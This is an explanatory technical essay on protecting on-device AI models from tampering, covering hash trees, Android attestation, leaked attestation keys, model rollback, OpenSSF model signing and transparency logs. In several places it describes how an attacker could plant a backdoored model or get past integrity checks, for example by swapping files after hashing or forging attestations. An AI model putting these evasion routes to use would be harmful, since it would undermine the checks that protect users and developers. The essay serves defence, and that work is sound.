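### Verifying a large file with a hash tree

Verified boot and fs-verity can check part of a file without reading the rest because they use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. The system divides the file into blocks, usually of 4 KiB, and hashes each one. With the common SHA-256 algorithm, a hash is 32 bytes, so 128 fit in a 4 KiB block. The system packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those and repeats until one block is left. The hash of that block is the root.

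For a 4 GiB model, the numbers are:

| Level | What it contains | Blocks of 4 KiB |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | The weights | 1,048,576 |
| First level of hashes | 1,048,576 hashes | 8,192 |
| Second level | 8,192 hashes | 64 |
| Top level | 64 hashes, with the rest of the block set to zero | 1 |

The tree has 8,257 blocks and takes up about 32 MiB. This fits the rule in *fsverity.rst*, Debian's copy of the kernel documentation, that a large file's tree is about 1/127 the size of the file.

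Suppose an attacker changes one 8-bit weight, stored at byte 3,000,000,000. Counting from zero, this byte is in block 732,421 of the model. The change affects the tree as follows:

1. Block 732,421 now has a different hash, which is stored in block 5,722 of the first level.
2. That block has therefore changed too, and so has its hash in block 44 of the second level.
3. The hash of block 44 changes in the top block.
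4. The hash of the top block, which is the root, no longer matches the one the developer signed.

The attacker could also rewrite the stored tree to match the new weight, but this would produce a different root. Keeping the old root would require finding two different blocks with the same SHA-256 hash, which nobody knows how to do. The phone therefore needs to trust only the 32-byte root and can leave the tree on ordinary storage.

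To check one block of weights, the phone hashes that block and at most three blocks of the tree, or 16 KiB in total. This suits language models, because a phone that runs short of memory may drop some weights and read them again later. An app that hashed the file only once, at the start, would not detect changes made to those weights before they were read again.

The root alone doesn't identify a file, because a small file containing only the top block of the tree would have the same root as the 4 GiB model. So fs-verity hashes the root together with the file's size and the tree's settings, and the developer signs the result.

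Android uses the same method for apps. Since Android 11, a developer can sign a hash tree of the whole package, which lets a phone check parts of a large package as they arrive, according to the Android Open Source Project's *APK signature scheme v4*.

### What Google documents about its own models

On Android, Gemini Nano runs in a system service called AICore, which also downloads and updates it. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore is isolated from most other apps, and only a full system update can change the list of exceptions. It also has no direct internet access, so it fetches models through a separate, open-source app called Private Compute Services.

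These restrictions reduce the number of programs that could interfere with the model. The same document does not describe a signature or hash check on the weights after the download or when AICore loads them. Google may well have one, but outsiders cannot tell from the document what it covers.

Google's *Private Compute Services* (2021) lists an ordinary download function for resources "like updated ML models" and another, Protected Download, which can check a file against a public log to confirm that Google released it. It mentions models only in connection with the ordinary function and does not state whether Gemini Nano uses Protected Download.

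Websites that use Gemini Nano in Chrome get even less information about the model. According to Google, a user can look up the installed version on one of Chrome's internal pages, but a website's code cannot request it. A site therefore has no direct way to refuse an old or unexpected model.

### Remote attestation step by step

All the checks so far happen on the phone. A bank that relies on a face check running on a customer's phone needs evidence that it can verify elsewhere, since the customer may be the attacker. Attestation provides some. On Android, the process in Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* works roughly like this:

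1. The bank's server sends the app a fresh random number, called a challenge.
2. The app asks the phone's secure hardware to create a new pair of keys. The private key stays in the hardware.
3. The hardware produces a certificate that contains the new public key, the challenge and a description of the phone. It signs the certificate with an attestation key, which the app cannot read.
4. The app sends the server this certificate and a chain of others. Each certificate in the chain vouches for the next, starting from a root that belongs to Google.
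5. The server checks every signature in the chain and makes sure that Google has not revoked any of the certificates.
6. The server compares the challenge and the description with the values it expects, and decides whether to trust the phone.

The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing a certificate recorded before the phone was compromised. The server must do the check because a compromised phone could fake the result.

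The server can protect a model from copying by encrypting the model's decryption key with the new public key, so that only this phone's hardware can recover it. This does not stop tools such as ModelXtractor, which copy the decrypted weights from memory. The server can also protect a decision, such as the result of a face check, by accepting only results signed with the new private key.

### Whether the report identifies the model

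The description in step 3 is detailed. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, it can include:

- whether the new key is in a TEE, a separate security chip or only in software
- whether the phone passed verified boot, and whether its owner has unlocked it to install other systems
- a hash of all the data that verified boot protects
- the Android version and the dates of the latest security updates
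- the app's name, its version and a hash of the developer's signing certificate

Android's attestation record has no field for a model file. The hash of the verified data would indirectly cover a model on the system partition. The app's name, version and certificate identify a model inside the package, provided that Android checked the package properly and the developer released only one package with that version number. The record does not identify a model that the app downloaded later.

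Google's Play Integrity service uses similar evidence to return verdicts on whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributed, whether the phone is a genuine certified Android device, and whether the user's account got the app from Google Play. It doesn't identify a separately downloaded model either. In its advice on Gemini Nano, Google mentions Play Integrity only as a way to protect the cloud models that an app may use when the phone can't run a model itself.

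A developer can partly fill the gap. The app could hash the model it is about to load, combine the hash with the server's challenge and sign both with the attested key. This would expose a backdoored model that remains after a restart has ended the attacker's control, because an unmodified app on an unmodified system would report a hash that doesn't match the genuine model's. It would not help while the attacker still controls the system, since the attacker could make the app hash the genuine file and then load another.

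The server also needs a list of acceptable hashes. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* makes this point about cloud services, where a measurement is useful only to someone who can match it to software they have reviewed. The developer can hash the released file of a downloaded model, but a version that the phone compiled for its own chip could have a different correct hash for every combination of chip and system version.

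Even this would prove only which model the app loaded, not which model produced a particular answer. In a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif says that no production system signs each answer to tie it to a specific model version. He is proposing such a system, so he has an interest in stressing its absence, but neither of Android's attestation services signs answers this way.

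### When attestation keys leak

An attestation is trustworthy only while the key that signs it stays secret. Someone who extracts the key from one phone can use it on an ordinary computer to sign an attestation for a nonexistent phone with a locked system, the latest updates and the bank's genuine app. The certificate chain still leads to Google's root, so a verifier can detect the forgery only if the key is on Google's revocation list.

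According to Google's documentation, Google finds leaked attestation keys on social media and other public sites, through reports from researchers and by analysing attestations. It usually revokes them within several days, but may take longer if the revocation would affect many phones or if it can first give those phones new keys. Until then, an attacker can use a leaked key to get a server to release a model's decryption key, and the server cannot take that key back.

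Google's main response is Remote Key Provisioning. Phones used to receive their attestation keys in the factory, and many phones could share one key, so revoking it also affected innocent owners. Now a phone gets short-lived certificates from Google's servers, and Google can revoke a single phone's access. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method. Google introduced a new root certificate in February 2026, and phones with remote provisioning were to use only that certificate by 10 April.

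Older phones still have factory keys and use the old root, so a server that accepts them remains exposed to leaked keys. The server could demand more evidence from these phones or give them only less valuable models. With remote provisioning, the certificate chain includes the approximate number of certificates the phone received in the past 30 days. A number far above average may mean that someone is using one real phone to produce attestations for many others.

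Mistakes in checking the chain can be as damaging as a leak. Someone who holds a properly attested key can use it to sign an extra certificate that falsely describes another key, then add that certificate to the end of the chain. Google therefore warns that servers should trust only the description nearest the root. Servers should also reject attestations from very old phones that lack secure hardware for attestation, because those phones sign with a key that is published in Android's source code and that anyone can use.

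### Old models with valid signatures

An old model can have a valid signature and a known weakness, like the old TEE software that Busch, Mao and Payer found phones still accepted. An attacker could put the old model back after the developer has released a corrected version.

Android's developers have dealt with this problem for the operating system. In the attack they describe, the attacker first exploits a flaw that gives control of the phone only until it restarts. The attacker uses that time to install an older version of Android with a more serious flaw, which gives permanent control. To prevent this, the phone checks the version against a record in tamper-evident storage. A-SIT Plus, whose software checks attestations, notes that not all devices advertise this protection.

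None of these version records covers a model that an app downloads. The developer could put the lowest acceptable model version inside the app's signed package and raise it with each update. Android normally blocks replacing an app with an older version, so an attacker could not easily lower that minimum. If the app already contacts a server, the server can specify which version it accepts.

### Changes after the measurement

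Android's attestation describes the phone at the moment the key was created. If an attacker later takes over the running system, the certificate doesn't change. Requesting a new one may not reveal the attack, because the boot information describes how the system started, and the attacker may have changed only what is in memory.

An app that hashes a model file and then reopens it to load the model has a similar gap. An attacker who swaps the file between the two steps gets a backdoored model past the check. The app can avoid this by hashing the same in-memory copy that it will use, though this is harder when the model is too large to keep in memory. Using fs-verity also solves the problem for the stored file. But no file check detects changes an attacker makes to the weights once they are in memory.

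### An app without its check

An attacker who can rewrite an app can delete the code that checks its model, and may also be able to delete a signature check like the one that blocked DeepPayload.

Moving the decision to a server makes this much harder. The attacker has to sign the altered app with a different key, so the attestation contains a different certificate hash and the server can reject it. But this hash comes from the main operating system. The Android Open Source Project describes the field as the platform's "belief" about which apps may use the attested key. An attacker who controls the running system could therefore pass off an altered app as the genuine one while the phone still reports a normal startup.

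An app that works entirely offline gains little from attestation, because no outside server decides whether to trust the device. Its developer has to rely on Android's package signature and on checks that the phone's owner can remove.

### A common format for signing models

Until recently, developers who wanted to sign a model had to invent their own method. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a common tool in April 2025, which Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. In June the group defined the file format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

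*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature that covers a list of files and their hashes. The list can include the weights, settings, tokenizer and other supporting files, so checking the signature can reveal swapped labels as well as altered weights. The signature is a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to change the model's format. Developers can sign with their own keys, with company certificates, or through Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an online identity so that developers don't have to look after a long-term key.

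NVIDIA, an early adopter of model signing, has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users who follow its instructions download the model, the signature and the certificate for checking the signature from NVIDIA's own services. An attacker who took control of those services might be able to replace all three, and the check would still succeed for a new user. A user who had saved the original certificate would notice the change.

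Other adoption is harder to measure. Google (2025) planned to build signing into machine learning frameworks and the upload process of model-sharing sites. In October 2025, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was still labelled "alpha", which normally means early test software, six months after the project declared version 1.0. Android's documentation on app signatures and verified boot does not mention OMS, so a developer who wants a phone to check an OMS signature would probably have to build the check into the app.

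Quantizing a model changes almost every weight, so the original signature no longer matches and whoever quantized the model has to sign the result. A user then knows who did the conversion but not whether it came from the claimed original. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, addresses this with three levels of signing. At the first, developers sign each model as a single item. At the second, linked signatures also record which models and other components it came from. At the third, software can automatically check these records against an organisation's rules. The second level would help people who download GGUF files from volunteers, though it would only tell them where a backdoor might have come from.

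### Proof of origin is not proof of good behaviour

A signature check, like a hash comparison, will not reveal a backdoor that the supplier added before signing the model. A signature also cannot show that the developer meant to release the file. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* gives stolen signing keys, malicious employees and internal test versions as examples.

To address this, Google keeps a public log. Google promises that every production Google app for Android released after 1 May 2026 will have an entry, and that nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence. If an attacker steals Google's signing key and makes a special version for one victim, that version will either be missing from the log or be visible to everyone. Google's earlier log for system apps gives a harmless example of an entry that can't be removed. Entry 39 is a test entry added by mistake, and Google says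 it cannot delete it.

Apple similarly promised that every user would get the same version of NeuralHash, and a log like this makes such a promise easier to check. But each entry in Google's app log contains only the hash of an app's package, the hash type, and the app's name and version number, so the log doesn't cover models that the app downloads separately from its package. The log also doesn't prevent attacks, and it helps detect them only if someone checks it. Google told Help Net Security that it was working to include other developers' apps (*Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*).

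### Who decides what a phone may run

Attestation lets companies refuse service to people who have modified the software on their own phones. An owner may install another version of Android for privacy, or to get security updates that the manufacturer no longer provides, and then find a banking app won't work. The refusal can be unreasonable, since an unmodified phone with years-old software may be easier to attack.

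Google's new log has raised the same concern. A post in the Privacy Guides Community, *What does Google's "Binary Transparency" for its apps mean for microG?* (May 2026), suggested that apps might one day check the log before running. This could exclude people who use microG, an open-source replacement for some of Google's services. Google presents the log as a tool for users and researchers, and has not announced any requirement for apps to check it. But the concern is plausible, because companies can already use attestation to refuse modified phones.

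Supporters of attestation can reply that it also serves owners. The Auditor app (attestation.app) lets people check their own phones for tampering. It records a phone's details during the first check and looks for unexpected changes in later ones. A similar tool that included the model's hash could help someone worried about a replaced model.

Android's attestation also doesn't require a manufacturer's operating system. It has a separate status for a phone that passed verified boot with a key its owner installed, and it includes a hash of that key. A bank could therefore accept well-maintained alternative systems by adding their keys to its list, but it may see little reason to do the extra work. Play Integrity makes it even easier to accept only phones that Google has certified.

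The conflict is hardest to avoid when the owner might be the attacker, as with the bank's face check, and the customer then has to give up some control. There is much less reason for a summarising or translation app to refuse a modified phone, because a replaced model would mainly harm the owner. The app could warn the owner that the model has changed and let them decide whether to use it.
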